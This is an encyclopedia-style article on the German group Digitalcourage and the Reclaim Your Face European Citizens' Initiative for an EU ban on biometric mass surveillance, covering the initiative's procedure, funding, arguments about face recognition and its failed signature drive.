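# Digitalcourage and the Reclaim Your Face European Citizens' Initiative against biometric mass surveillance

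## The rules of a European Citizens' Initiative and who ran this one

Reclaim Your Face is a coalition of civil society groups that campaigned for a European Union ban on biometric mass surveillance, its name for the indiscriminate use of technologies such as face recognition in public places. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of digital rights groups, led the campaign. The coalition collected signatures for a European Citizens' Initiative (ECI) from 17 February 2021 to 1 August 2022. An ECI is an official EU petition that obliges the European Commission to respond if at least one million EU citizens sign it, including a minimum number in each of at least seven member states. The initiative closed with 78,092 signatures. Digitalcourage, a German digital rights association, helped to pay for the initiative and led the German campaign with the Chaos Computer Club, an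 association of hackers, and Digitale Gesellschaft, another digital rights group.

### Digitalcourage before 2021

Digitalcourage is a non-profit association in Bielefeld, Germany. Rena Tangens, padeluun and other early internet activists founded it in 1987 as FoeBuD, and it took its present name in 2012. Since 2000 it has hosted the German BigBrotherAwards, a yearly negative prize for companies and institutions that it accuses of abusing personal data. Digitalcourage's *Transparenzbericht* (transparency report) lists EDRi among its memberships. The association's income in 2023 was about EUR 1.3 million, some 85% of it from donations and membership fees. In December 2024 it had 21 paid staff filling about twelve full-time posts.

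Digitalcourage opposed face recognition well before the initiative. In 2017 the supermarket chain Real and the postal company Deutsche Post tested screens that estimated customers' age and sex from their faces to choose advertisements. Digitalcourage filed a criminal complaint and mobilised consumers, and Real ended its test on 27 June. Digitalcourage's *Jahresbericht 2017* (2019) attributes this to public pressure, and other accounts agree. The news site Netzpolitik, in its *Surveillance Capitalism* coverage, reported that Real switched off the scanners in 41 test stores because it feared damage to its image. According to Richter (2018), a data protection authority had quickly cleared the system because it collected data anonymously and stored them only briefly.

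From 1 August 2017, the federal police spent six months testing three face recognition systems on live camera streams at Berlin's Südkreuz station, the federal government told the Bundestag. Digitalcourage joined the protests there. Paul Gerstenkorn, one of its activists, argued that the technology would produce fuller profiles of citizens than its advocates admitted, according to DW's *Facial recognition divides German public*. The association next turned to Saxony, where a planned police law would have allowed face recognition in a border zone covering 30–50% of the state. Biometric Update's *Czech, Polish and German rights groups criticize plan for facial recognition* reported its joint statement against the plan with the Czech group IuRe and Poland's Panoptykon Foundation, which both later helped to lead Reclaim Your Face.

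In January 2020 Digitalcourage was one of five members of an alliance called Gesichtserkennung stoppen ("Stop face recognition"). The alliance opposed an interior ministry plan for automated face recognition at 135 railway stations and 14 airports, according to *Bündnis fordert Verbot automatisierter Gesichtserkennung* (2020) by FIfF, an association of computer scientists that was also a member. The ministry's draft law went on hold, at least for a time. Three of the five members later led the German part of Reclaim Your Face.

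### Three terms

Biometric data are data about a person's body or behaviour, such as their face, that can identify or profile them. FIfF's *Europäische Bürgerinitiative für eine Zukunft ohne biometrische Massenüberwachung* (2021) also includes veins, voice, gait and the way someone types. The association argues that such data need special protection because people cannot change them as easily as a stolen password.

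The AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, uses the term "remote biometric identification" for identifying people at a distance by comparing their biometric data with a database. Facial recognition software measures features in a camera image and looks for a match among stored templates, as Berlin's data protection commissioner explained in *Biometrische Gesichtserkennung* (2017) at the start of the Südkreuz test. Identification is "real-time" if the comparison happens while the person walks past, for example when a station camera picks out someone on a police list and alerts officers. It is retrospective if the police later compare a recording with the database to find out who was there. AlgorithmWatch's *Biometrische Überwachung* (2023) contrasts both with recognition that a person chooses to use and that stays on one device, such as unlocking a phone with one's face. People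 whose faces the police compare with a database typically do not know that it is happening.

Biometric mass surveillance is the campaign's own term for the indiscriminate or arbitrarily targeted use of biometric data in publicly accessible spaces, including online. EDRi (2021) gave live face recognition in city centres as an example. The term is broader than the AI Act's "remote biometric identification" because the organisers also wanted to cover profiling. Real's advertising screens identified nobody, so they would fall outside the AI Act's term, but a system that guesses the age and sex of everyone who looks at a screen could still fall under the campaign's.

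### From registration to the Commission's answer

The procedure follows the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/788 on the European citizens' initiative* (2019), which has applied since January 2020. The formal organisers are a group of at least seven individual EU citizens of voting age who live in at least seven different member states. Members of the European Parliament do not count towards the seven. The group appoints a representative and a substitute to deal with the EU institutions. Its members share liability for any damage they cause by breaking the law intentionally or through serious negligence.

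The organisers must ask the Commission to register the initiative before they collect signatures. The Commission normally has two months to decide. It may refuse only if the group fails to meet the formal conditions or if the initiative is manifestly outside the Commission's power to propose laws, abusive, frivolous, vexatious or contrary to EU values. If the only obstacle is the Commission's powers, it must tell the organisers within a month, and they can then amend the initiative, keep it as it is or withdraw it.

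Signature collection must begin within six months of registration and normally lasts up to twelve months. Citizens sign online or on paper, and each signature counts towards the total for the signatory's country of nationality, wherever that person lives. The personal data required also depend on nationality. Germans and the nationals of eight other states enter a full postal address and date of birth, while those of the remaining 18 states enter a personal identification or document number. This requirement was awkward for a privacy campaign, and Reclaim Your Face told supporters on its page *Why a European Citizens' Initiative?* that the regulation imposed it and the campaign had no control over it.

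A successful initiative needs one million signatures in all. In at least a quarter of the member states, which means seven of 27, it must also reach a national threshold. The formula is

national threshold = the country's seats in the European Parliament × total seats in the Parliament.

The Parliament had 705 seats when the Commission registered this initiative, so Malta, with six seats, had a threshold of 4,230 signatures (6 × 705). Germany, with the most seats, had the highest threshold. The table in the regulation's original annex, which still includes the United Kingdom, did not apply here. The seven lowest thresholds add up to 36,660 signatures, so an initiative can meet the geographical requirement with far fewer than a million signatures.

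Organisers who meet both conditions have three months from the end of collection to submit the signatures to the national authorities. Each authority then has three months to check the signatures of its own nationals and certify how many are valid. It can use random sampling to do this. Organisers who fall short cannot submit their signatures, and the Commission closes the initiative. Reclaim Your Face fell short, so the national authorities never verified its signatures, and its total is the number collected.

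After receiving the last certificate, the organisers have another three months to submit the initiative to the Commission. The Commission must meet them within a month of submission, and the European Parliament must offer them a public hearing within three months of submission. On its own page, the campaign told supporters only that the Commission "may ask for a debate" in the Parliament. Within six months of publishing the valid initiative, the Commission must set out its legal and political conclusions, the action it intends to take, "if any", and its reasons.

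A successful initiative obliges the Commission to respond, but not to propose a law. Wahl (2021), in *Commission Admits Initiative against Biometric Mass Surveillance*, noted that the Commission could follow the request or turn it down, as long as it explained its reasoning. The Commission had turned down successful initiatives before, including One of Us, which sought to end EU funding for activities that destroy human embryos and gathered well over a million signatures. The Commission declined to propose that legislation in 2014, and the EU courts upheld the decision in 2018 and 2019. The coalition told its supporters about this limit in Reclaim Your Face's *Get involved in our campaign*, which explained that the Commission would have to say why it was "or [was] not acting" and recommended the ECI as a way to put the subject on the EU agenda and show wide public support.

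### What the registration decision settled

The organisers filed their first request on 15 October 2020. On 11 November the Commission replied that it could not register all of it. An ECI can request only proposals for legal acts, but the organisers had also asked for a Commission recommendation, infringement procedures (legal action against member states that break EU law) and comprehensive research. They submitted an amended version on 7 December, and the Commission registered it on 7 January 2021 as the "Civil society initiative for a ban on biometric mass surveillance practices".

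In its *Commission Implementing Decision of 7.1.2021 on the request for registration* (2021), the European Commission found that a law of this kind did not manifestly exceed its powers, which was enough to meet the competence requirement for registration. It identified two possible treaty bases, one on data protection and one on the internal market. Which of them applied, or whether both did, would depend on whether the law banned the use of biometrics or strictly regulated it.

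Four accompanying measures in the annex stayed outside the registration:

- guidance to member states on carrying out the law;
- an end to Commission funding for research into biometric mass surveillance technologies;
- a duty on member states to notify their data protection authorities of any use;
- legal force for the ethics guidelines of the Commission's expert group on AI.

The Commission added that if it proposed a law, it could consider the guidance, a role for the data protection authorities and the content of the ethics guidelines, but it did not say the same about research funding.

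The European Commission took no position on whether a ban was justified when it registered the initiative. It stated in its press release, *European Citizens' Initiative*, that it had not yet analysed the substance. The Commission had by then registered 76 initiatives and refused 26, so registration was not much of a distinction.

### Seventeen months instead of twelve

Collection opened on 17 February 2021, the date of EDRi's *New ECI calls Europeans to stand together* (2021), and was due to end on 16 February 2022, but the pandemic pushed back the deadline almost immediately. EU emergency rules allowed the Commission to extend collection by three months whenever restrictions seriously hampered paper collection and public information in at least a quarter of the member states, or in states with more than 35% of the EU's population.

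Two days after the opening, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/360* (2021) moved the end date to 1 May 2022. At the start of February 2021, five member states had reported national lockdowns and eleven had reported local ones. By April the figures were seven and twelve, and on 3 June the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/944* (2021) extended the period again, to 1 August 2022. This gave the organisers about seventeen and a half months in total. But the extra time came at the end of the period, while the lockdowns fell in its first months, when campaigners would normally be out on the streets introducing a new campaign.

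### Who did the work and who paid

Twelve groups launched the campaign in November 2020, according to *#ReclaimYourFace* (2020), a notice from the American privacy organisation EPIC. EDRi counted 22 members in January 2021, FIfF counted more than 40 in March, and by August 2022 there were 76. The campaign's website lists 22 organisations, including Digitalcourage, as leaders of the movement. It separately lists a larger number of partners and a few political supporters, including the youth wing of Germany's Social Democrats, two Pirate parties and four members of the European Parliament.

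EDRi coordinated the work at European level. The formal organisers of an ECI are individuals, so the Commission addressed its registration decision to the group of organisers, represented by Diego Naranjo and Riccardo Coluccini as contact persons. The campaign also lists them as its official representatives.

National groups ran the campaign in their own countries. In Germany, the Chaos Computer Club, Digitale Gesellschaft and Digitalcourage, all EDRi members, led a national alliance that also included AlgorithmWatch, FIfF and the German Informatics Society. Reclaim Your Face's *SUCCESS! New German government calls for European ban on biometric mass surveillance* (2021) credits the three lead groups jointly, without separating their contributions. Konstantin Macher spoke for Digitalcourage in that release, alongside a spokesperson for the Chaos Computer Club.

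The money is easier to attribute. Organisers must publish every source of funding above EUR 500 per sponsor, and the campaign declared six payments:

| Date | Funder | Amount (EUR) |
|---|---|---:|
| 28 October 2020 | EDRi | 8,663 |
| 21 December 2020 | EDRi | 10,393 |
| 1 February 2021 | Digitalcourage | 2,000 |
| 31 March 2021 | EDRi | 8,393 |
| 1 June 2021 | EDRi | 13,840 |
| 1 August 2021 | EDRi | 3,497 |
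| **Total** | | **46,786** |

Digitalcourage was the only declared funder besides EDRi and gave about 4% of the total. This probably understates its contribution, because the regulation treats voluntary help that has no quantifiable value separately from funding, so unpaid work on the German campaign would not appear in these sums. The association's *Transparenzbericht* does not show the full contribution either, because its accounts are for 2023, after the initiative had closed, and do not list spending by campaign.

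## The demand for a ban and how it was argued

The organisers asked the Commission for a law that "explicitly and specifically prohibits biometric mass surveillance". Under the official text on Reclaim Your Face's website, the ban would bind private companies as well as the police and other public bodies. It would cover developing, deploying and using such surveillance systems, "even on a trial basis". FIfF complained that authorities and companies were bringing the technology into public places by saying that they only wanted to test it at first.

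In the annex, the organisers said the law should prohibit biometric identification, profiling and "related processing or capture" in publicly accessible spaces, including online. Covering online spaces would extend the ban to face search engines such as PimEyes, which lets anyone look up a stranger from a photograph. In *Gesichtserkennung*, a study for a Bavarian research institute, Bauer, Gogoll and Zuber (2021) put the number of people in the PimEyes database at about 900 million. The organisers also objected to systems that claim to predict emotions or behaviour, which they said had no reliable scientific foundation.

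### Why a ban and not stricter safeguards

Two EU laws already restricted the use of biometric data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing data that identify people by their bodies, unless those people consent or a law permits it, for example because of a substantial public interest. The looser Law Enforcement Directive lets police process such data when this is strictly necessary, suitably safeguarded and authorised by EU or national law. A contributor to about:intel's *Discussion Prompt* objected that these conditions enable police use rather than ban it, leaving campaigners and data protection authorities on an "endless treadmill" of new cases.

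The organisers made much the same complaint in the annex. They said national courts and data protection authorities had struck down individual systems, but many operators had shown no evidence of assessing the risks beforehand, and the directive still let member states legalise such uses.

Bauer and colleagues concluded that live face recognition in public places was already illegal in Germany, because no statute authorised it. They also concluded that PimEyes and its American competitor Clearview AI were already breaking the GDPR, because the people in their databases had not consented. The GDPR was hard to enforce against companies abroad, and a new ban would not make it any easier to reach PimEyes, which had moved to the Seychelles. An EU ban would make more difference to the police, because it would prevent national parliaments from passing laws to authorise their use of live face recognition.

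The Commission first considered banning face recognition in public places for five years, but dropped the idea in its February 2020 White Paper on AI. It proposed instead to classify remote biometric identification as "high risk" and require checks before use. The organisers replied that the Commission had not fully examined the effect on fundamental rights. They believed that if it had, it could only have found such uses disproportionate. Their case for a ban depends on the claim that these uses are always disproportionate, because then none could honestly pass a check.

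They also cited a survey by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, in which 83% of Europeans opposed sharing their face data with authorities and 94% opposed sharing it with private entities. These figures indicate unease about sharing face data, but they don't measure how many people would oppose its use in a police search for a kidnapped child.

### Four arguments, and whether a perfect system would answer them

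Face recognition makes mistakes, but fewer than it used to. Bauer and colleagues reported that some systems reached 99.97% reliability under ideal conditions. They added that even complete reliability would not by itself make a system lawful. Any of the campaign's arguments that rest only on errors get weaker as the technology improves.

The campaign's argument about suspicion rests on the premise that a government needs a good reason to watch someone. A camera looking for one wanted person has to scan every face that passes, including those of people the government has no reason to watch. In *Biometric mass surveillance as general monitoring*, Reclaim Your Face concluded that such systems treat everyone as a potential suspect and turn the presumption of innocence "on its head". That is a stretch if the presumption is taken as a rule for criminal proceedings, because nobody is accused when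 a scan finds no match. But German constitutional law supports the underlying complaint. According to Bauer and colleagues, the Federal Constitutional Court treated video surveillance of a public place as a very serious interference because it affected many people who had given no cause for it. Even a perfect system would have to scan everyone who passes, so better technology would not resolve this objection.

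The "chilling effect" is the tendency of people who feel watched to conform. The campaign argued that people who expect a camera to identify them may stay away from a protest, and that this damages freedom of expression and assembly even if the police never use the data. Digitalcourage stated the premise in an undated flyer on video surveillance: "Wer sich beobachtet fühlt, verändert sein Verhalten" ("Anyone who feels watched changes their behaviour"). The association added that a dummy camera has the same effect as a real one.

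If so, accuracy is irrelevant, and a perfect system might frighten people more. But the dummy camera is also a problem for the campaign. If any camera makes people conform, banning face recognition but keeping the cameras would remove only part of the effect, and the campaign needs evidence of how large that part is. Digitalcourage called it proven that people under surveillance make less use of their rights, but its flyer names no study. Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament who supported the campaign, mentioned reports of self-censorship from Serbia in Greens/EFA's *Why we must stop biometric surveillance in the EU*. The argument is plausible, but this is weak evidence for it.

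A third argument is that biometric data is permanent. People cannot replace a leaked face or leave it at home, as the Dutch coalition member Bits of Freedom pointed out in *Biometric surveillance*. A leak or an unwanted database entry can therefore expose someone for life. Better accuracy makes this worse, because whoever holds the data can find the person more reliably. The argument is strongest against large stores of face data such as Clearview's, and weaker against a station camera that immediately deletes every face without a match. Taken alone, it would also count against face data in passports, which the campaign did not seek to ban.

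The argument about discrimination has two parts, and only one of them depends on errors, so a perfect system would remove that part. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study that Bauer and colleagues describe, found that three commercial systems worked better on men and on lighter-skinned faces. The systems classified faces rather than matching them to a police list, so the results bear most directly on profiling. In a 2020 follow-up, Microsoft's and Amazon's systems showed almost no difference between skin types in classifying sex, although differences remained for age. Biometric Update's *The multi-national push to ban facial recognition in public spaces* also reported that newer tests by the US standards agency NIST found less bias.

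Greater accuracy would not change where the police put the cameras or whom they look for. One of the coalition's examples was the Italian city of Como. EDRi's *New ECI calls Europeans to stand together for a future* (2021) accused the authorities there of targeting migrant communities, which they could do even with a system that never confused two people.

Even without bias, small error rates matter when a system scans large crowds. At Südkreuz, where about 300 volunteers played the wanted persons, the best single system had an average hit rate of 82.8% in the second phase. The federal police reported more than 90% for all three systems combined, with false matches below 0.1%. The Chaos Computer Club accused them of making the results look better by combining the systems. Even at a false-match rate of 0.1%, a station with 100,000 passers-by a day would produce about 100 false alarms daily,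 probably far more than the number of wanted people walking through.

### The case for narrow exceptions

Few of the campaign's opponents asked for unlimited face recognition. In April 2021 the Commission proposed to prohibit the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with exceptions for three purposes:

- searching for particular victims of crime or missing children;
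- averting a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack;
- finding suspects in serious crimes on an EU list that carry a maximum sentence of at least three years.

A court or an independent authority would have to approve each use, though in urgent cases the police could seek approval after starting. Each member state could decide whether to allow any such use.

Bauer and colleagues thought the German constitution would require even tighter limits. They wanted searches allowed only with a judge's order, and only to avert a concrete danger to something as important as life or liberty or to solve an especially serious crime. Each search would have to be short and limited to places where the wanted person was likely to appear. Parliament would also have to weigh the new power against all the surveillance powers the state already had. They recommended that parliament pass no such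 law until a broad public debate had settled whether society accepted the technology.

Limited searches approved by a judge are a serious alternative to a ban. If a child has been kidnapped and a judge approves a search at two stations for one afternoon, the intrusion on each passer-by is brief and the possible benefit is very large. In its flyer, Digitalcourage argued that cameras do not prevent violence, and that "Aufklärung allein" ("solving crimes alone") does not justify cutting back fundamental rights. That is a reasonable objection to recording everyone in case a crime occurs, but only a partial reply to the kidnapping case, where a live match could lead officers to the child in time.

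The campaign's better reply is that the search would still scan everyone at the station, and that earlier safeguards had failed. The EU's data protection authorities took a similar view in June 2021, when they called for a complete ban because the technology would irreversibly damage people's expectation of being anonymous in public. The disagreement is partly about values and partly about whether the police would keep to narrow exceptions once the cameras and databases were in place.

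Some police did not want the exceptions either. Heise online's *Data protection amendment* reported a "surprising consensus" between police and activists at a later Bundestag hearing on data protection law, with both favouring a ban on biometric surveillance in public spaces.

### Is "biometric mass surveillance" precise enough for a law?

The term "biometric mass surveillance" is clear enough as a campaign slogan, but it leaves hard cases for lawmakers to settle in a legal ban. In the objectives, the organisers asked the Commission to "strictly regulate" biometrics and to prohibit systems "insofar as" they can lead to unnecessary or disproportionate interference with rights, so a government could argue that a judge-approved biometric search for a child is proportionate and therefore legal. In the annex, however, the organisers described identification in public spaces as inherently disproportionate,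 which would rule out the same search.

A ban could also miss profiling systems such as Real's advertising screens if it borrowed the GDPR's definition of biometric data. Bauer and colleagues explain that under this definition, face data count as biometric only if they serve to identify someone. It is also hard to tell which police searches of recordings a ban would cover. Bauer and colleagues saw no fundamental objection to comparing a suspect's image from a video with a police database, but they thought that scanning footage of huge crowds, as after the 2017 G20 summit in Hamburg, needed its own law. The word "indiscriminate" suggests a line somewhere between these two cases, but its exact position is unclear.

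An initiative does not have to be a finished statute, but the European Commission recorded that the organisers had also submitted a draft legal act. Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Stellungnahme zum „Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit“*, worded their demand differently, asking for a ban on "biometric mass recognition systems" used by public or private bodies. This wording names a type of system, so nobody has to prove that it amounts to surveillance, but a law would still need to define "mass".

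### The German version of the message

In March 2021 FIfF described several German disputes alongside the foreign examples. The Südkreuz trial showed that the federal police wanted the technology, and the plan for 149 stations and airports showed that the interior ministry meant to use it widely. The draft federal police law of early 2020 would have let officers compare camera footage with biometric data automatically. A later draft omitted the clause, which FIfF counted as a success for the protests. But the ministry denied that it had given up the idea. It considered its legal position sound and said that the open question was public acceptance.

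Saxony had gone further and passed its police law, so campaigners could present face recognition as a power already in law. Opponents filed a constitutional complaint against the law in December 2020.

Cologne is a weaker example. The campaign claimed that hundreds of thousands of people there had been under "biometric surveillance" outside LGBTQ+ venues, places of worship and doctors' surgeries. FIfF also listed Cologne under biometric surveillance, but it described the dispute as being about police video surveillance, and a camera that films people does not necessarily recognise them. A speaker at a Chaos Computer Club event argued that an operator can easily add recognition software to existing cameras. That makes the Cologne cameras a reasonable worry, but it does not show that they were used to identify anyone.

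### Paper bags and a short film

The pandemic limited street protest, so the coalition used actions that a few people could carry out and photograph. In 2021, activists wore paper bags over their heads in public for #PaperBagSociety. Reclaim Your Face wrote that this started discussions with curious passers-by, and did not credit the action to any single organisation. Shortly before Human Rights Day on 10 December, paper bags also appeared on the heads of statues and monuments. Digitale Gesellschaft's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2021* joked that the statues had decided to rebel against face recognition, and asked whether a bag was now the only protection from cameras.

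On 28 December 2021 the Chaos Computer Club hosted the online premiere of *Reclaim Your Face*, a short film by the video artist Alexander Lehmann, as announced in erdgeist's *Online Premiere of the Short Film "Reclaim Your Face"* (2021). The film presents the dangers of biometric surveillance and calls on viewers to support the initiative. According to EDRi's *Short Film "Reclaim Your Face"* (2022), it was released in several languages, including German, English, Italian and Danish, under a licence that let anyone share it. The premiere also included a talk by two activists who had sent German authorities several freedom of information requests about video surveillance and face recognition.

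None of these accounts names Digitalcourage as an organiser of the paper bag actions or the film, although it may have taken part through the German alliance. Its promotion of the campaign as a whole is easier to document. In the flyer's box on Reclaim Your Face, Digitalcourage warned that adding AI recognition to cameras creates "eine ganz neue Dimension der Überwachung" ("a whole new dimension of surveillance"). A week before the deadline in July 2022, it appealed for signatures "um ein Verbot automatisierter Gesichtserkennung durchzusetzen" ("to push through a ban on automated face recognition"), as quoted in *Verbot automatisierter Gesichtserkennung* (2022). Face recognition is much easier to explain on a flyer, but it is narrower than what the initiative wanted to ban.

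In December 2022, four months after signature collection closed, the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, the Thomas Dehler Foundation and the association LOAD gave the campaign an honorary prize for digital civic engagement, according to Digitale Gesellschaft's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2022*. LOAD was itself a campaign partner. In her speech, the former federal justice minister Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger took up the argument about the chilling effect, saying that the mere feeling of constant surveillance makes people's decisions less free and so interferes with their fundamental rights.

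## Collecting signatures in Germany and the final count

By December 2021 the German campaign included more than 16 organisations and had held over 14 events, according to EDRi's *New German government calls for European ban on biometric mass surveillance* (2021). Its members also joined street protests and "Twitter storms", in which supporters post about a subject at the same time. EDRi credits this work to the three lead groups jointly.

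Much of the recruiting that can be traced to a single group was aimed at people who already followed technology policy. The German Informatics Society backed the initiative on the day collection opened and later circulated the campaign's open letter on a mailing list (*Offener Brief an Mitglieder des EU Parlaments*). In *Sign now* (2021), published a month after the opening, Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club asked readers of the blog of Tor, an anonymity network, to sign. rC3's *Reclaim Your Face!* (2021) announced a talk on the initiative at c-base, a Berlin meeting place for hackers, on 28 December. In 2022 Digitale Gesellschaft ran an online training session and gave a talk and workshop at a Dutch hacker camp. At European level, the coalition went beyond this audience and worked with football supporters, LGBTQ+ advocates, a Roma and Sinti rights group and a trade union federation.

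### What a German signatory had to enter

Germans who wanted to sign had to enter their surname, all their first names, their postal address and their date of birth. Signatures from Germans living outside the EU counted only if the signatories had registered their residence with the responsible German embassy or consulate. This condition applied to no other nationality.

Signatories had to give their home address, linked to a political opinion, to an organisation many had probably never dealt with. People who worry about databases are likely to hesitate more than most. EDRi's *Who, What, Why?*, which addressed readers who had not signed because of questions about their data, explained that a contractor stored online signatures in an encrypted database. Only designated organisers held keys, and they could use them only to pass the data on for verification. EDRi could not look up whether a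 particular person had signed. The German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) certified the system on 11 February 2021, six days before collection began, although BSI's *Certificates issued* notes that a certificate is not an endorsement.

It is unknown how many people gave up at the form. The form may have put off some privacy-minded supporters, but it does not stop an initiative from doing well in Germany. Germans supplied almost 5 million of the 17.8 million verified signatures for the 14 European Citizens' Initiatives that had succeeded by February 2026, more than any other nationality, according to *Data & Figures* (2026) by the European Citizens' Initiative Forum, an EU advice service for organisers.

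### Newsletters and paper instead of targeted advertising

The coalition refused to buy targeted advertising on social media, which it called "surveillance ads". Platforms target ads by profiling their users, so buying them would have meant paying for the profiling the campaign opposed. Instead, the coalition relied on its partners to share posts, send newsletters and talk to people directly. EDRi admitted that this put the campaign at an "extra disadvantage" and made signatures much harder to collect.

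The coalition's 76 organisations represented over half a million supporters, according to Reclaim Your Face's *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022). If all of them had signed, the initiative would have had about half the signatures it needed. The coalition had to persuade hundreds of thousands of other people, so giving up one of the usual ways of reaching them was a serious disadvantage.

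Until July 2021 people could sign only online. The campaign then added paper forms, which supporters could download and return by email or post. Reclaim Your Face's *Sign the ECI on paper* warned them to choose the form for their nationality, not their country of residence, because the wrong form would invalidate the signature. Right2Water, an initiative for a right to water and sanitation, had succeeded in 2013. Unlike Reclaim Your Face, it collected on paper from its early days, without waiting for its online system to work properly, according to Mehr Demokratie, a German association for direct democracy.

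Street collection came even later. In December 2021 the coalition was planning to train volunteers the following year. It eventually trained over 80 people from more than seven countries in a "Bootcamp" on biometric surveillance, data protection during signature collection and how to approach people offline. Activists then collected signatures in Germany, Portugal, Italy, Czechia and Greece, and held street actions in Milan, Turin, Rome, Prague and Athens in May 2022.

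Collecting signatures on paper is slow. Green European Journal's *The success story of the Right2Water European Citizens' Initiative* describes a high error rate in paper signatures. Organisers cannot leave the lists unattended in public, because they contain personal data, and many signatories need help to fill them in. At the beginning of May 2022, Reclaim Your Face still needed about 929,000 signatures, so eighty volunteers would have had to collect more than 11,000 each.

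### Did all six successful initiatives use targeted advertising?

In its closing post, the campaign said that only six of the 90 initiatives ever started had reached a million signatures. It added, without giving a source, that "All 6 used social media targeted advertising". The European Citizens' Initiative Forum's *ECI Infographic 2022* (2022) lists the six as One of Us, Right2Water, Stop Vivisection, Minority SafePack, Stop Glyphosate and End the Cage Age.

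The claim is roughly right for End the Cage Age, an initiative against caging farm animals. Its organisers ran paid social media campaigns, but they told the European Citizens' Initiative Forum that these were "helpful, but not a deciding factor". In the Forum's *Right 2 Water* (2021), Right2Water's organisers stressed their use of Facebook events and groups, which are not advertising. They also described a sketch on a German prime-time television show that brought in around 200,000 signatures. They may also have bought advertisements.

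Stop Vivisection, which opposed animal experiments, declared only EUR 23,700 in funding. Even if it had spent all of this on advertising at one euro per signature, it would have gained less than 3% of a million signatures. The evidence therefore confirms paid social media campaigns for one of the six initiatives, and the claim remains unconfirmed for the others. EDRi's own guide had made a weaker claim, that "most other ECIs" used targeted advertising.

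Advertising does not guarantee success either. End the Slaughter Age, an initiative to end livestock farming subsidies, had fewer than 20,000 signatures with six months to go when it began paying for advertising, according to Plant Based News' *End the Slaughter Age*. It is not among the 14 successful initiatives.

### From 2,840 signatures a day to 90

Reclaim Your Face's *How do we make a change?* gives the final total as 78,092, or 7.8% of the target. Earlier totals come from archived copies of the campaign's home page for February 2021 and May 2022, its review of 2021, and Statewatch's *Seeking your support for a specific ban on biometric mass surveillance practices* (2021), an open letter to the Commission.

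| Date | Signatures | Average per day since the previous count |
|---|---:|---:|
| 28 February 2021 | 31,284 | about 2,840 |
| 1 April 2021 | over 43,500 | about 380 |
| 15 December 2021 | almost 65,000 | about 80 |
| 2 May 2022 | 70,864 | about 40 |
| 1 August 2022 | 78,092 | about 80 |

The coalition needed about 1,890 signatures a day to reach a million in the seventeen and a half months available. In the first eleven days it averaged more than the 2,740 a day that the original twelve months would have required. Over the remaining 519 days it averaged about 90 a day, and at that rate it would have needed another 28 years.

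The pace roughly doubled in the last three months, when volunteers were out on the streets and Digitalcourage and others made their final appeals. The totals do not separate paper from online signatures, so it is unclear whether the street work or the appeals helped more. The increase added only about 7,200 signatures.

All these figures are unverified, because national authorities check signatures only if an initiative reaches its target. The check can remove many signatures. End the Cage Age collected over 1.6 million and had 1.4 million left after validation, according to Compassion in World Farming's *First successful ECI on farmed animal welfare* (2020). Reclaim Your Face permanently deleted all its signatures after the initiative ended, as its *Privacy Policy* explains, so nobody can now check how many were valid.

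### How close Germany came to its threshold

Germany's national threshold was 67,680 signatures (96 seats × 705). The European Commission's *Minimum numbers of signatories for initiatives registered on or after 16/07/2024* lists this figure in its table for the earlier period in which this initiative was registered. On 1 December 2021, EDRi reported that almost 30,000 Germans had signed. That was about 44% of the threshold and nearly half of all signatures collected in the EU by then.

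Organisers must report their national totals to the Commission at least every two months during collection, and have three months afterwards to report the final number for publication in its register, according to the European Citizens' Initiative Forum's *Sammlung von Unterschriften* (2023). But the campaign's closing post repeated "almost 30,000" in a passage that closely follows EDRi's text from eight months earlier, so it may have copied an old figure. If the German share of signatories stayed the same, about 36,000 Germans had signed by the end, or 53% of the threshold. Even if every signature after 1 December had come from Germany, the German total would have been below 45,000.

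Germany missed its threshold on any assumption, although it supplied by far the largest share of the campaign's signatures. The rest of the EU had supplied only about 35,000 by December 2021, slightly fewer than the seven lowest national thresholds combined. The initiative was therefore failing both to reach the threshold in at least seven countries and to collect one million signatures overall.

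### Why so few people signed

The pandemic clearly delayed street collection, but it does not explain how the pace of signing changed. People signed fastest in February 2021, when several countries were in lockdown, and the daily average had fallen by almost 90% by the end of March. It did not recover when campaigners could go outside again. Another initiative, Save Cruelty Free Cosmetics, collected over 1.2 million validated signatures in 2021 and 2022, according to PETA's *We Did It! European Citizens' Initiative Validated With 1.2 Million Signatures*. However, it had far more money, with about EUR 2.2 million in declared funding.

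Reclaim Your Face declared EUR 46,786 in funding, or about 60 cents for each signature it collected. Stop Vivisection succeeded on about half as much, and Stop Finning, an initiative against the trade in shark fins, on EUR 17,400, so a small budget makes success harder but not impossible. The refusal to advertise can explain only part of the shortfall. If the coalition had spent all its declared funds on advertisements at one euro per signature, it would have gained fewer than 47,000 signatures. To close the gap through advertising, it would have needed a much larger budget as well as a change of policy.

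A more likely explanation is that the coalition's existing supporters signed in the first weeks and the campaign never reached a larger audience. This is an inference from the totals, since the campaign did not publish a breakdown of who signed. But other initiatives began in a similar way. Stop Destroying Videogames gathered 350,000 signatures in its first month and 10,000 in the next, according to the European Citizens' Initiative Forum's *How the 'Stop Destroying Videogames' ECI went viral* (2025). It had 450,000 with two months left. Then a YouTuber's video won over some of the best-known people in gaming, and the initiative finished with 1.4 million. It also had around 4,000 volunteers, who sought out online broadcasters and asked them to mention it.

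A student initiative to ban conversion practices, which try to change people's sexual orientation or gender identity, had no funding and had collected 250,000 signatures after eleven months. Six days before the deadline, the Belgian singer Angèle shared its link, and it closed with 1.25 million, one of its organisers recalled in the European Citizens' Initiative Forum's *Shades of success* (2025). Right2Water's television sketch had worked in much the same way. Both accounts come from successful initiatives and leave out those that approached celebrities without success. Still, they show that an initiative can reach a mass audience without buying targeted advertisements. Reclaim Your Face had a short film and many expert allies, but its signature totals show no comparable surge after the first weeks.

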